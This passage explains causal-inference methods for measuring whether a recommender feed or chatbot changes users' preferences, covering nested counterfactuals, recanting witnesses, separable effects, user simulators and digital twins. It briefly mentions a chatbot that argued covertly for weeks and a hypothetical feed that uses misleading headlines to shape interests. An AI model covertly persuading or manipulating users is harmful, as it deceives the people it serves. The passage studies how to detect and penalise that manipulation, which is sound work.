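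The same thing happened with data from a real trial of letters that encouraged people to vote. When the researchers grouped people by sex, age or past voting, the estimated chance that someone who would have voted without a letter still voted after receiving one was above 100%. After they adjusted for other characteristics, it was exactly 100%. Taken at face value, that estimate means the letters deterred nobody, but the usual methods for calculating confidence intervals fail at 100%. Estimates can also be imprecise. In a simulation with 10,000 people and a true q₀ of 30%, the standard error was 5 percentage points.

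The paper argues that both conditions can hold exactly only in unusual circumstances, because whatever predicts someone's baseline outcome usually also affects how they respond to the treatment. This is a serious problem for preferences. For example, among people who would not care about finance under the baseline, those who used to read about it are probably easier to interest in it than those who never did.

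### Comparing how widely outcomes vary

If a trial records how strong each preference is, researchers can compare the spread of outcomes in the two groups. A feed that raised everyone's interest by the same amount would shift the whole distribution without changing its spread. A difference in spread, beyond what chance would produce, therefore shows that the individual effects differ. In terms of variances,

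Var[Y(π)] = Var[Y(π₀)] + Var[effect] + 2Cov[Y(π₀), effect]

The last term, the covariance, measures whether the effect tends to be larger or smaller for people who would have been more interested anyway. A trial doesn't measure it, but its possible values are limited, so the standard deviation of the individual effects must be at least the difference between the two groups' standard deviations and at most their sum. If interest in finance has a standard deviation of 0.20 with the baseline feed and 0.25 with the agent's feed, the individual effects have a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.45.

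Equal spreads do not show that the feed affected every user equally. If half the users would be at 0.3 under the baseline and half at 0.7, the agent's feed could move each half to the other's value. Both groups in the trial would then have the same average and spread, even though the feed raised half the users by 0.4 and lowered the other half by 0.4. With yes-or-no preferences, comparing spreads adds nothing to comparing percentages, because the variance, p(1 − p), depends only on the percentage. It is 0.25 under the baseline and 0.24 under the agent policy in both populations A and B.

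The comparison requires no assumptions about individuals beyond those of the trial itself, but its result depends on the survey scale. Users already near the top of the scale can't move up much, so the measured effects will differ even if the feed influences everyone equally.

### Counting people with large effects

*Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find a minimum number of people for whom an effect exceeded a given size. Suppose a company wants to test the claim that its feed raised the interest of at most ten participants by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale. The company lowers the agent group's outcomes as far as the claim allows. It assumes the feed had an enormous effect on the ten people with the highest outcomes and moves them to the bottom of the ranking, then subtracts 5 points from everyone else in the group.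 If the agent group still ranks higher against the baseline group than random assignment would plausibly produce, the company can reject the claim and conclude that the feed raised more than ten people's interest by more than 5 points.

Researchers can repeat the test with other numbers to set limits on the quantiles of the individual effects, meaning the largest effect, the second largest and so on. Caughey and colleagues applied the method to 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not. They treated exposure as random after matching and concluded with 90% confidence that benzene would increase a form of chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by more than five percentage points in at least nine.

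The method can also detect effects that an average hides. In one simulation, a treatment raised the outcomes of 114 people by 2 and lowered those of six people by 50, so its average effect was negative. The method still found, on average, that the treatment had helped at least 36 of the 120 people.

The method is attractive for studying preferences mainly because a company needs only random assignment and users who don't affect each other. Testing in both directions might show that a system had strengthened a preference in some people and weakened it in others. But each test gives only a minimum for the number of people affected, and this can be far below the true number, as it was in the simulation. The minimum may well be zero if the effects are small compared with the ordinary differences between people. That would be the likely result for the chatbot that argued in secret for eight weeks,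 because its average effect was so small.

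## Assumptions that join two histories of one person

A large randomized trial is enough to estimate a feed's average effect on users, but it is not enough on its own to apply the path-specific objective. The objective also requires only an average across users, not the number of users the feed has changed. But each term in this average combines two histories of the same person, with rewards earned under the agent policy and preferences formed under the baseline policy.

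### Clicks from one history, interests from another

Suppose a finance story appears at the top of every user's feed on the last day of the three months. Let M be 1 if the user is interested in finance by then and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the user clicks on the story. Statisticians who study such problems usually write a for the treatment, here the agent policy, and a′ for the alternative, here the baseline policy. M(a′) is then the interest the user would have under the baseline policy. Y(a, m) is whether the user would click with the agent's feed if something set their interest to m. Combining the two gives

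Y(a, M(a′))

which is whether the user would click with the agent's feed if they had the interest they would have had under the baseline. This is called a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical outcome sits inside another. The objective of Farquhar and colleagues has the same form, with a whole course of preferences in place of M(a′).

Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, explains the idea with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, each treated patient would have to take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Giving everyone the same dose would not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts.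 To learn how much aspirin each patient would take without the drug, researchers would have to test the same patients with and without it. Two separate groups cannot replace this, however well they are randomized.

A trial of Ruth's feed has the same gap. The company sees M(a′) in the baseline group but not how those users would respond to the agent's feed, and it sees clicks in the agent group but not M(a′).

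In the running example, 60% of users are interested in finance under the agent policy and 50% under the baseline. Suppose that in the agent group, 40% of interested users and 10% of the others click on the story, so 28% click overall. Suppose also that nothing else affects both interest and clicks in that group. Then 40% of all users would click if they were interested, and 10% if they were not.

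Half the users would be interested if they had their baseline interests. If everyone who would click when interested is in that half, and everyone who would click when not interested is in the other half, 50% of users would click. If each group is in the opposite half, nobody would click. The trial's results are consistent with both cases and with any percentage in between.

### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

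Researchers usually close this gap with an assumption called cross-world independence:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) | W, for every m

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically unrelated to", and W stands for characteristics recorded before the trial. The assumption is that if users with the same recorded characteristics had all their interests set to the same level, those who would have been interested with the baseline feed would click on the agent's feed as often as those who would not. The assumption gets its name from treating the two policies as two "worlds", since no user can experience both.

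Pearl uses this assumption to turn the nested counterfactual into something a trial can estimate. For users who share the same W, the first step is to split the average by baseline interest:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ_m E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] × P(M(a′) = m)

The conditional average on the right is the part no trial can supply, because it describes responses to one feed among people defined by their interests with the other. Cross-world independence lets us drop the condition:

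= Σ_m E[Y(a, m)] × P(M(a′) = m)

Each remaining factor concerns only one policy, so we can replace it with data from one group:

= Σ_m E[Y | a, m] × P(m | a′)

The last line is the mediation formula. It multiplies the agent group's click rate at each level of interest by the share of the baseline group at that level. For the whole population, the company would average the result over W.

Random assignment justifies using the baseline group's interests in the final step, but not the agent group's click rates, because only the feeds, not the interests, were assigned at random. If people with high incomes are more interested in finance and also more likely to click regardless of their interests, the company must include income in W.

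In the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 25%. The feed actually gets clicks from 28% of users, so the objective would include 25 percentage points and exclude the 3 gained by changing people's interests.

### Two models that fit the same experiments

Whether cross-world independence holds depends partly on what researchers mean when they draw a causal diagram. Take the simplest one, in which the policy affects interest and clicks, and interest affects clicks. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its causes and an error term:

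M = f_M(A, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y)

A is the policy, and each ε contains everything else that affects its variable, including chance. The error terms are independent, and each person has the same error terms under every policy. M(a′) is therefore f_M(a′, ε_M), which differs between people only because of ε_M, and Y(a, m) differs only because of ε_Y. Cross-world independence follows because ε_M and ε_Y are independent.

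James Robins, a statistician and epidemiologist, developed a weaker model for the same diagram that requires independence only within one policy at a time. For instance, among users of the agent's feed, no hidden trait may affect both interest and clicks. The model doesn't restrict how a person's interest with one feed relates to their clicks with the other, so it doesn't imply the mediation formula.

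An experiment that set people's interests as well as their feeds could in principle check the independence that Robins's model requires, but not the additional independence that Pearl's requires. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) reports that checking the additional independence would require a crossover trial without carryover. Lasting preference change rules out such a trial because the effects of the first feed would persist while people used the second.

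Andrews and Didelez show that cross-world independence can fail even when the treatment does not change any third factor that affects both the mediator (the variable in the middle, here interest) and the outcome. Many researchers treat the assumption as safe in that case. Andrews and Didelez consider whether knee replacement improves quality of life by making people walk faster, and imagine a genetic marker that damages the knees of people over 50 and slows their walking. Surgery removes this effect, because the marker cannot damage an artificial joint. But the marker also slows healing, so after surgery it causes scarring that lowers quality of life.

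Among people who have surgery, the marker affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among those who don't, it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. The marker therefore does not confound walking speed and quality of life within either group. However, it links a person's walking speed without surgery to their quality of life with surgery, which the assumption rules out. The marker is hypothetical, though Andrews and Didelez cite evidence that genes affect both scarring and walking speed in later life.

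Something similar could happen with a feed. Suppose half the users are careful readers. With the baseline feed, careful readers notice the occasional finance story and often come to like the subject. The agent's feed shows so much finance that reading carefully no longer makes a user more likely to become interested. But it also uses misleading headlines, which careful readers avoid.

| | Careful readers | Other readers | All users |
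|---|---|---|---|
| Interested under the baseline policy | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Interested under the agent policy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Would click on the agent's feed if interested | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Would click on the agent's feed if not interested | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Would click on the agent's feed with baseline interests | 18% | 20% | 19% |

The last column contains the same trial results as before, so the mediation formula still gives 25%, but the correct figure is 19%. The feed gained 9 points by changing people's interests, three times the formula's estimate, because it put off the people who would have been interested anyway.

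If the company had recorded who the careful readers were, it could have applied the formula separately to them and to everyone else, and obtained 19%. But it would have had no reason to do so from the usual search for confounders. Careful readers are no more interested than other people in the agent group, and they click more in the baseline group only because they are more interested.

Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example with 327,680 combinations of plausible values. When quality of life was either good or bad, the formula was wrong by at most 4 percentage points, which can still be a large share of a small effect. In one case, the true effect of surgery by routes other than walking speed was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. If cross-world independence was not assumed, the simulated data were consistent with any effect from −42 to +57 points. When they measured quality of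 life on a continuous scale, the error reached about three standard deviations of the random variation in the outcome. These figures depend on values chosen for knee surgery, so they do not show how large the error would be for a feed.

Andrews and Didelez note that researchers can identify the average without cross-world independence if they assume that the treatment adds the same amount to a person's outcome at every level of the mediator. For Ruth's feed, the agent's choice of headline would have to raise clicks equally whether or not the user cared about finance, which is hard to believe of a system designed to match stories to interests.

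### When one event belongs to both histories

So far, the policy has affected clicks only through interest. But people often become interested in finance by reading about it, and the feed receives a reward when they read. Even Pearl's model cannot solve the problem this creates.

Imagine a feed that offers a two-part article about pensions. Let S be 1 if a user reads part one and 0 otherwise. Under the agent policy 60% of users read it, and under the baseline policy 50% do. Suppose that everyone who reads part one becomes interested in pensions and nobody else does. People read part two only if they have read part one and are interested. The feed earns a reward for each part that a user reads.

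The path-specific objective treats interest as delicate state and reading as robust state. Part one is easy to score because 60% of users read it under the agent policy. For part two, the objective combines what the user read under the agent policy with the interest they would have had under the baseline. A user therefore counts as reading part two only if S(a) = 1 and S(a′) = 1, meaning they would have read part one with either feed.

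The objective depends on the share of such users, P(S(a) = 1 and S(a′) = 1), and the trial shows only that this share is between 10%, as in population B, and 50%, as in population A. If the two readings were independent, the share would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

Pearl's model doesn't make S(a) and S(a′) independent. S(a) is f_S(a, ε_S) and S(a′) is f_S(a′, ε_S), and both contain the same error term because they describe the same person. If they were independent, knowing that Ruth would read the article with one feed wouldn't help us predict whether she would read it with the other. A positive correlation seems more likely, which would put the share between 30% and 50%. Recording who read part one doesn't help either, because the company would still observe each person with only one feed.

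Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like S a recanting witness. Along one path to the reward it behaves as if the system had followed the agent policy, and along another as if the system had followed the baseline, like a witness who changes their story. More exactly, a variable is a recanting witness if it meets three conditions:

- the treatment affects it along a path that the researcher wants to count;
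- it affects the outcome along a path that the researcher wants to count;
- it also affects the outcome along a path that the researcher wants to exclude.

Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival directly, which depends on whether a patient would have it with AZT, but it also determines who gets antibiotics, which here depends on whether the same patient would have it without AZT. Pneumonia is therefore a recanting witness, and no experiment can answer the question. Researchers can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this diagram headaches affect survival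 only through the painkillers patients take.

"Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects" proves that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. Without one, experiments can identify the effect, provided the error terms are independent, as in Pearl's model. This answered a question Pearl had left open in an earlier paper.

The proof of the first part uses two imaginary populations. In one, a third of people would have S = 1 only with the treatment, and the other two thirds only without it. In the other, a third would have S = 1 either way, a third only without the treatment, and a third never. Every possible experiment gives the same results in both, with S = 1 for one third of people who get the treatment and two thirds of those who don't.

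Suppose the outcome occurs if S is 1 along either path to it, or if a fair coin lands heads. In the first population, everyone has S = 1 in exactly one of the two histories, so the path-specific calculation gives a probability of 1. In the second, the third of people who never have S = 1 have the outcome only if the coin lands heads, so the probability is 5/6. Since the experiments give the same results in both populations but the answers differ, no analysis of those results can give the right answer for both.

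Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse its condition. They write that experiments fail to identify the effect if and only if there is no such variable, but experiments fail if there is one. Their conclusion about the path-specific objective is still correct. Their example, the robust state one step after the action, is a recanting witness because it affects reward directly and also affects the delicate state one step later.

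Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid when studying preferences. Anything a user values now that also shapes what they want later could be one, such as a good article, a useful lesson or a helpful conversation. The problem disappears if the rewards for each are separate and added together. If the feed earned one reward when someone read part one and another when someone was later interested in pensions, whether or not they were the same person, the company would need only the 60% and the 50%. The problem arises in the example because reading part two depends on the combination of having read part one and being interested in pensions.

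### Drawing a preference at random

Some statisticians have responded by changing the question to one that experiments can answer. The most common substitute is the interventional effect. It replaces M(a′), the user's own baseline interest, with a random draw from the baseline interests of people who share the user's recorded characteristics. If G(a′) is the draw, the new quantity is

E[Y(a, G(a′))]

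Because the draw is random, it is unrelated to how the user would respond to the agent's feed, so no cross-world assumption is needed. The mediation formula then gives the right answer as long as nothing unrecorded confounds interest and clicks within a group. For the feed with careful readers, the answer is 25% if the company didn't record which users were careful readers. That figure was wrong for the earlier question but is correct for this one. For the two-part article, the answer is 30% in both population A and population B.

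Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline is similar, because it also draws a possible future at random instead of using the person's own.

This gives up the connection to any particular person. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) applies a test that the statistician Miles proposed. Suppose that for every person, either the treatment doesn't change the mediator or the mediator doesn't change the outcome. Then the treatment doesn't change anyone's outcome through the mediator, so a measure of the effect along that path should be zero. Miles showed that the interventional effect can fail this test.

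To see how, imagine 200 users in four groups of 50:

- One group would be interested in finance with either feed, and they click on the agent's finance story because they are interested.
- Another would be interested with neither feed, but would click if they were.
- The agent's feed makes a third group interested, but they get their financial news from podcasts and never click.
- The remaining users are never interested and never click.

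The feed has changed the interests of 50 people and gained no clicks by doing so. Fifty people click, and the same 50 would click with their baseline interests. If baseline interests are instead drawn at random, each user has a one-in-four chance of drawing an interest, because a quarter of users would be interested under the baseline. About 25 of the 100 people whose clicks depend on interest would then click. An objective based on such draws would take away half the feed's reward, even though its influence gained no clicks. Recording more characteristics would reduce the problem, because the draws would come from people more like the user.

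Interventional effects are also hard to check in practice, because a direct check would require researchers to give people randomly drawn values of the mediator. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, remark that doctors would rarely do this even with a medical mediator. It is even harder to see how a company would give Ruth a randomly chosen interest in finance.

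### Splitting the chatbot in two

Researchers can study separable effects without setting anyone's preferences. They divide the treatment into two components, one that affects the outcome only by changing the mediator and one that affects it in every other way. They then ask what would happen if people received one component without the other, which an ordinary trial of the modified treatment can answer.

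A chatbot is a good candidate because developers can edit its instructions. Suppose a company has a chatbot that helps people manage household budgets, and wants to reward it for being useful but not for making people keen on investing. The company could divide the chatbot's behaviour into helpful content, such as better calculations and clearer answers, and preference-shaping content, such as remarks about how exciting the stock market is. Turning each kind on or off gives four versions. The company randomly assigns users to these versions and, after three months, records whether each user is interested in investing and whether they came back with a money question in the final week.

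| Version of the chatbot | Interested in investing | Came back |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and preference-shaping content (the agent policy) | 60% | 28% |
| Helpful content only | 50% | 25% |
| Preference-shaping content only | 60% | 22% |
| Neither (the baseline policy) | 50% | 20% |

The company can read the number it needs from the second row. The full chatbot raises the share of users who come back by 8 percentage points. The helpful content accounts for 5 of those points, and adding the preference-shaping content accounts for the other 3, for which the company would give no credit.

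The trial also provides some checks on the split. The helpful content should not change people's interest in investing, and in this example 50% are interested with or without it. The preference-shaping content should bring people back only by making them interested, so among users with the same interest, those with the full chatbot should come back as often as those with helpful content only. Here, 40% of interested users and 10% of the others come back with either version.

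Either check could easily fail with a real chatbot. Velez and colleagues' secretly arguing chatbot, for example, left people slightly less willing to keep using it, and the persuasive content need not have changed their views on the issue to have this effect. The helpful content could fail too. A clear explanation of how index funds work is useful, but it may also make someone want to invest. Like part one of the pensions article, it both earns reward and forms an interest, so it doesn't belong in either component. Removing it would make the chatbot worse, but keeping it would leave in some of the preference change.

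Even if a split passes every check, the trial can miss individual changes that cancel out. For example, helpful content might leave the share of interested users at 50% by making 10% of users interested and putting another 10% off. Chen and Lin prove that if the split holds only on average, the separable effect can fail the same test as the interventional one. If the split holds for every individual, the separable effect equals the effect defined by the nested counterfactual, but no experiment can confirm this condition.

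The method is therefore more persuasive the more closely its components match parts that a developer can separate. Nabi and Benkeser think it may be reasonable in carefully engineered cases, such as a vaccine with one ingredient that produces immunity and another that causes side effects, but more contentious for other treatments. An advantage of the modified chatbot is that the company could release it. The trial would then have measured the average effect of a real product, whether or not it showed what any user's history would have been.

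### Finding a trait that reveals the baseline preference

Nabi and Benkeser keep the original nested counterfactual and propose that a susceptibility marker would make it an ordinary quantity. This marker is a characteristic that people have before treatment and that determines what their mediator would be without treatment.

In one of their examples, the treatment is a vaccine, the mediator is infection and the outcome is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either infection or vaccination. The marker is present in people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection if they were unvaccinated. It must satisfy two conditions. People without the marker never become infected, whether or not they get the vaccine. People with the marker always become infected if they don't get it. The marker then equals M(a′), infection without the vaccine, and we can rewrite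 the nested average as

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = E[Y(a, 1) | marker] × P(marker) + E[Y(a, 0) | no marker] × P(no marker)

No term on the right combines two policies. Each is the average for a group of people who already differed before the trial began.

These conditions imply that the vaccine can prevent infections but cannot cause any. To apply the conditions to a feed that creates interests, we would therefore have to let M = 1 mean that a user is indifferent to finance, so that the feed can remove indifference but not cause it. In the running example, the marker would then be present in the half of users who would stay indifferent with the baseline feed, and everyone else would be interested with either feed. This is monotonicity again, and it implies population A.

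If the company could record the marker, a trial would be a strict test of these conditions. The marker would have to predict every user's interest without error in the baseline group, and every user without the marker would have to be interested in the agent group. A survey before the trial might predict interest well, but probably not perfectly.

Nabi and Benkeser show that the mediation formula is correct if such a marker exists and some further conditions hold, even if researchers don't observe the marker. One condition is that the marker does not predict the outcome among people with the same treatment, mediator and recorded characteristics. For the feed, people whose interest the agent created would have to click as often as people who would have been interested anyway. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since an interest acquired from a feed last month may be weaker than one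 held for years. When nobody can observe the marker, researchers have to defend its existence and the other conditions by argument, much as they would have to defend cross-world independence. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

### Counterfactuals that an experiment can produce

Some experiments can sample a nested counterfactual, because in some systems different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input, even for a single person. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) uses the concept of realizability to specify which counterfactual actions an experimenter can carry out. A counterfactual can be well defined mathematically without being available to an experimenter, so Park and Lee state which capabilities each action requires.

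Pearl, for example, asks how often employers would hire men if they treated men's applications as though they came from women. Each man would keep the qualifications he acquired as a man, but the employer would respond to a different gender. This is a nested counterfactual, and an experimenter could produce it by changing the gender on the application form. The experiment is possible because the employer learns the applicant's gender from the form, which can be changed without changing how gender affected his education.

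A company could use timing to do something similar with a feed. It could give a random group of users the baseline feed for three months, so that their interests were M(a′), and then show them the agent's version of the page on the last day. The share who clicked would estimate the average of Y(a, M(a′)) without assuming cross-world independence. In the example with careful readers, it would be 19%, the correct figure, even if the company had not recorded who reads carefully. This design depends on carryover, which spoils repeated tests on one person, because the interests formed under the baseline have to last until the switch.

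The design also assumes that the agent's earlier choices affect the last day's clicks only through people's interests. If three months of misleading headlines would have taught users to distrust the feed, people who see such a headline for the first time will click too often. The experiment also keeps everything else as it was in the baseline history, including how often people open the app, which Farquhar and colleagues wanted to let the agent change. A company could try to correct for such differences, but only if it knew which ones mattered.

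Timing doesn't help with the two-part article. To score part two, the company needs people who have read part one, as they would have with the agent's feed, but who are as interested in pensions as they would have been with the baseline feed. Someone who read part one only because the agent recommended it has already become interested by the time they reach part two. The company could produce such people only if it could let them read part one without changing what they want.

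## Estimating a person's alternative history with a model of the user

To estimate how Ruth's preferences would have changed if she had seen a different feed since January, a company could simulate her. Carroll and colleagues propose training a model of the user on the click logs that a recommender already keeps, then simulating the user's response to the safe feed to get the preferences that their penalty requires. Such a model may accurately forecast how a population would respond to a new feed, but estimating what would have happened to one person requires assumptions that can't be tested with click logs.

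### Inferring where a user started

The logs record what the feed offered at each step and which item the user chose, but not what the user preferred. To infer preferences from choices, Carroll and colleagues assume that they know how one leads to the other. In their choice model, the probability that a user with preferences u picks item x is proportional to

(share of the page given to x) × exp(β xᵀu)

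where xᵀu is the item's value to the user and β measures how consistently users pick what they value most. They consider some assumption of this kind almost unavoidable.

They then train a neural network on the logs. The network estimates a user's next preferences from what the user has seen and chosen so far, and the choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices users made.

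This is enough to forecast what would happen if today's users switched to a new feed. But the old feed may already have pushed some of them to extremes, and a forecast that starts from today would miss that. The penalty requires the preferences a user would have had if the safe feed had been there from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. A second network works backwards and estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices.
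2. The user's first choice, which that network did not see, updates the estimate.
3. A third network learns to reconstruct users' recorded histories from their estimated initial preferences.
4. The program starts a simulated user from those initial preferences with an empty history. The safe feed supplies a page, the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, and both become part of the simulated history. The program repeats this to the end, runs the whole simulation many times and averages the results.

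The second step applies Bayes' rule. Suppose Ruth's later choices suggest a 60% chance that she started with a preference for finance and a 40% chance that she started with a preference for football. Suppose also that finance fans pick the finance story from a mixed page 80% of the time, and football fans 20%. If Ruth's first choice was the finance story, the chance that she started as a finance fan rises to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 86%.

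To train a new recommender, the program lets it serve simulated users and repeats these estimates at every step to calculate the penalty.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose behaviour they had programmed. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and users valued items close to their own preference. Most users started near 130°. Their choices were most predictable when their preferences were near 270° and, to a lesser extent, 80°, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them to either point. With a random feed, users mostly drifted towards one of these points, while a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove them to the other.

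The networks were trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and checked on another 2,500. The recommenders that produced these histories often behaved much like the random feed, so the baseline was easier to predict than it might be for a real company.

The table gives the total score per history, averaged over 1,000 histories. "True users" are the simulated users with their actual rules, and the "learned model" is the set of networks trained on the logs.

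| Recommender | Engagement | Value under random-feed preferences | Learned model's estimate of that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 5.28 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 6.40 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalty, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The penalised recommender did almost as well when it trained on the learned model as when it trained on the true users. In the last column, though, the learned model estimated a positive value for both recommenders without a penalty, when the true value was negative. It still ranked the penalised recommenders higher, so a company using it to choose between penalised and unpenalised recommenders would have chosen correctly. But a company using it to check a single feed could have concluded that users' random-feed selves would have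 liked that feed, when they would have disliked it.

Carroll and colleagues also simulated the users in their data with the random feed and compared the results with the networks' estimates. The networks were somewhat worse at estimating preferences under the random feed than at forecasting future preferences or recovering initial ones. The researchers suggest this is likely because the estimate of initial preferences is only approximate and the random feed differs from the feeds in the training data.

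### How specific the estimate is to one person

The method as designed carries over only the estimate of Ruth's initial preferences from her real history to the simulated one. The program samples everything after that afresh, so averaging over many runs gives the average path of people with Ruth's starting point. If Ruth got a better-paid job in week five, the simulated Ruth gets one only as often as other users who started out like her, whereas in the definition by Farquhar and colleagues, Ruth gets the job in both histories.

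With better networks, the estimate would still sample all later events anew. Carroll and colleagues also describe an exact calculation for a designer who knows the users' true rules. It keeps more information about the user's initial state, such as beliefs about what the feed will show, but it also samples all later events anew.

The experiments may have used an even less personal baseline. Carroll and colleagues explain in a footnote that they did not run the full procedure, because the random feed offers the same mix of items whatever the user does. They could therefore train a model to output preferences under that feed directly, "across the whole userbase", without simulating any choices. The wording does not make clear whether the model still took account of each user's estimated starting point. If it did, the baseline was an average over people who started alike; otherwise, everyone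 had the same baseline. The difference was probably small in this experiment because most users had nearly the same starting point, but it could be large for a real feed.

Even the more personal version could not distinguish between the two cases in which finance and football readers all start with the same preferences, because it would give their choices an average value of one half in both.

### Simulators that make the same predictions

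A programmer could try to make the simulation more personal by reusing the same chance events in both histories. But there is more than one way to do this, and no one can tell from the logs which is right.

Three hypothetical simulators model whether a user becomes interested in finance. Each takes as input the share p of users who would become interested with a given feed, where p is 0.6 for the agent's feed and 0.5 for the baseline.

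- The shared-draw simulator gives each user one random number between 0 and 1 and keeps it for every feed. The user becomes interested if the number is below p.
- The fresh-draw simulator does the same but picks a new number for each feed.
- The reversed-draw simulator keeps one number per user. With the baseline feed, the user becomes interested if it is below p. With any other feed, the user becomes interested if it is above 1 − p.

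| Simulator | Interested with both feeds | Only with the agent's | Only with the baseline | With neither | Share of interested agent users whose interest the agent created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 1 in 6 |
| Fresh draw | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 2 |
| Reversed draw | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 5 in 6 |

The shared-draw simulator produces population A, and the reversed-draw simulator produces population B. For any single feed, including one not yet built, all three simulators predict the same share of interested users, so they would get identical scores on any click log and in any randomized experiment. In practice, the answer about Ruth could depend on whether a programmer resets the random-number generator between two runs.

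Park and Lee give a medical example that works like the shared-draw simulator. Each patient has a hidden number between 0 and 1. With the first treatment, the patient recovers if the number is below 0.4, and with the second, if it is below some lower threshold. The first treatment would therefore cure everyone the second would. This can't be inferred from the recovery rates alone, because a model that draws a new number for each treatment could produce the same rates.

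Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, work out which counterfactuals experiments can determine. To prove that experiments can't determine a counterfactual, they find two models that give the same results for every experiment but different answers for the counterfactual, as Avin and colleagues did for recanting witnesses. Experiments can't determine how often a particular outcome with a treatment and a particular outcome without it would occur in the same person, unless researchers add an assumption such as monotonicity.

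Other counterfactuals can be estimated. Suppose half of all users would choose the agent's feed if they were free to, and 70% of those who choose it become interested in finance. If a randomized trial shows that 60% of all users would become interested with that feed, then 50% of the other half would, because 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. This 50% describes what would have happened to people who avoided the feed, but it is an average over them, so estimating it doesn't require knowing how any one person would have turned out both with and without the feed.

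### The causal hierarchy theorem

The simulators illustrate a more general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows Judea Pearl in dividing causal knowledge into three layers. The first covers what we can learn by observing, such as how often users of a feed are interested in finance. The second covers what would happen if we intervened, such as how many people would be interested in finance if everyone had to use the feed. The third covers what would have happened to the same people if something had been different.

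Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem states that knowledge of one layer almost never determines everything in the layers above it. Observing users is therefore not enough to answer every question about interventions, and even performing every possible experiment is not enough to answer every question about alternative histories. "Almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all causal models, so a model drawn at random has zero probability of being one. Bareinboim and colleagues add that more data or computing power can't overcome this limit. It would also apply to a more capable AI system trained on the same logs.

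One exception is a model in which the treatment completely determines the outcome. If everyone became interested in finance with the agent's feed and nobody did with the baseline feed, there would be only one way to pair the outcomes, but people's preferences are not this predictable.

Researchers can get around the theorem by ruling out some causal models in advance. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that they sometimes justify this with expert knowledge, and sometimes by arguing that the excluded models are a negligible fraction of the possible models. A company that picks the shared-draw simulator is also ruling out some causal models, whether or not it realises it.

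The missing information can also grow quickly as the system becomes more complex. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) studies networks of yes-or-no variables. It measures how much more information one would need to determine the counterfactuals, given the results of all experiments that fix variables at chosen values. In the families of models it examines, this amount grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables in a model of a user could leave about four times as much unknown.

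### Digital twins of real people

Researchers can also build a simulated user with a language model. They give the model a long record of a real person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and they call the result a digital twin. A twin can answer the same question under two conditions, so it provides both outcomes, only one of which we can observe in a real person.

In an influential early project, an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the researchers put each person's transcript, about 6,500 words, into the model's prompt. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents given both interviews and surveys scored 86% on the General Social Survey, compared with 74% for agents given only demographic facts. The score is the agent's accuracy divided by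 the person's consistency in repeating their own answers. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of questions two weeks later and the agent matches 69% of their answers, the score is 69/80, or 86%.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) released a similar public resource, with over 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. Its twins reached 87% of the same kind of benchmark.

The twins did much worse in a later test than these scores suggest. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 new studies and asked their twins the same questions. The 164 outcomes included whether people would share a news article or apply for a job.

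| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, measured as a fraction of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scores nearly as high as one given hundreds of their answers. The correlation is more relevant to Ruth's case because it measures how well the twins predict which people would answer higher than others. Using the full record more than doubled the correlation, but only to about 0.2.

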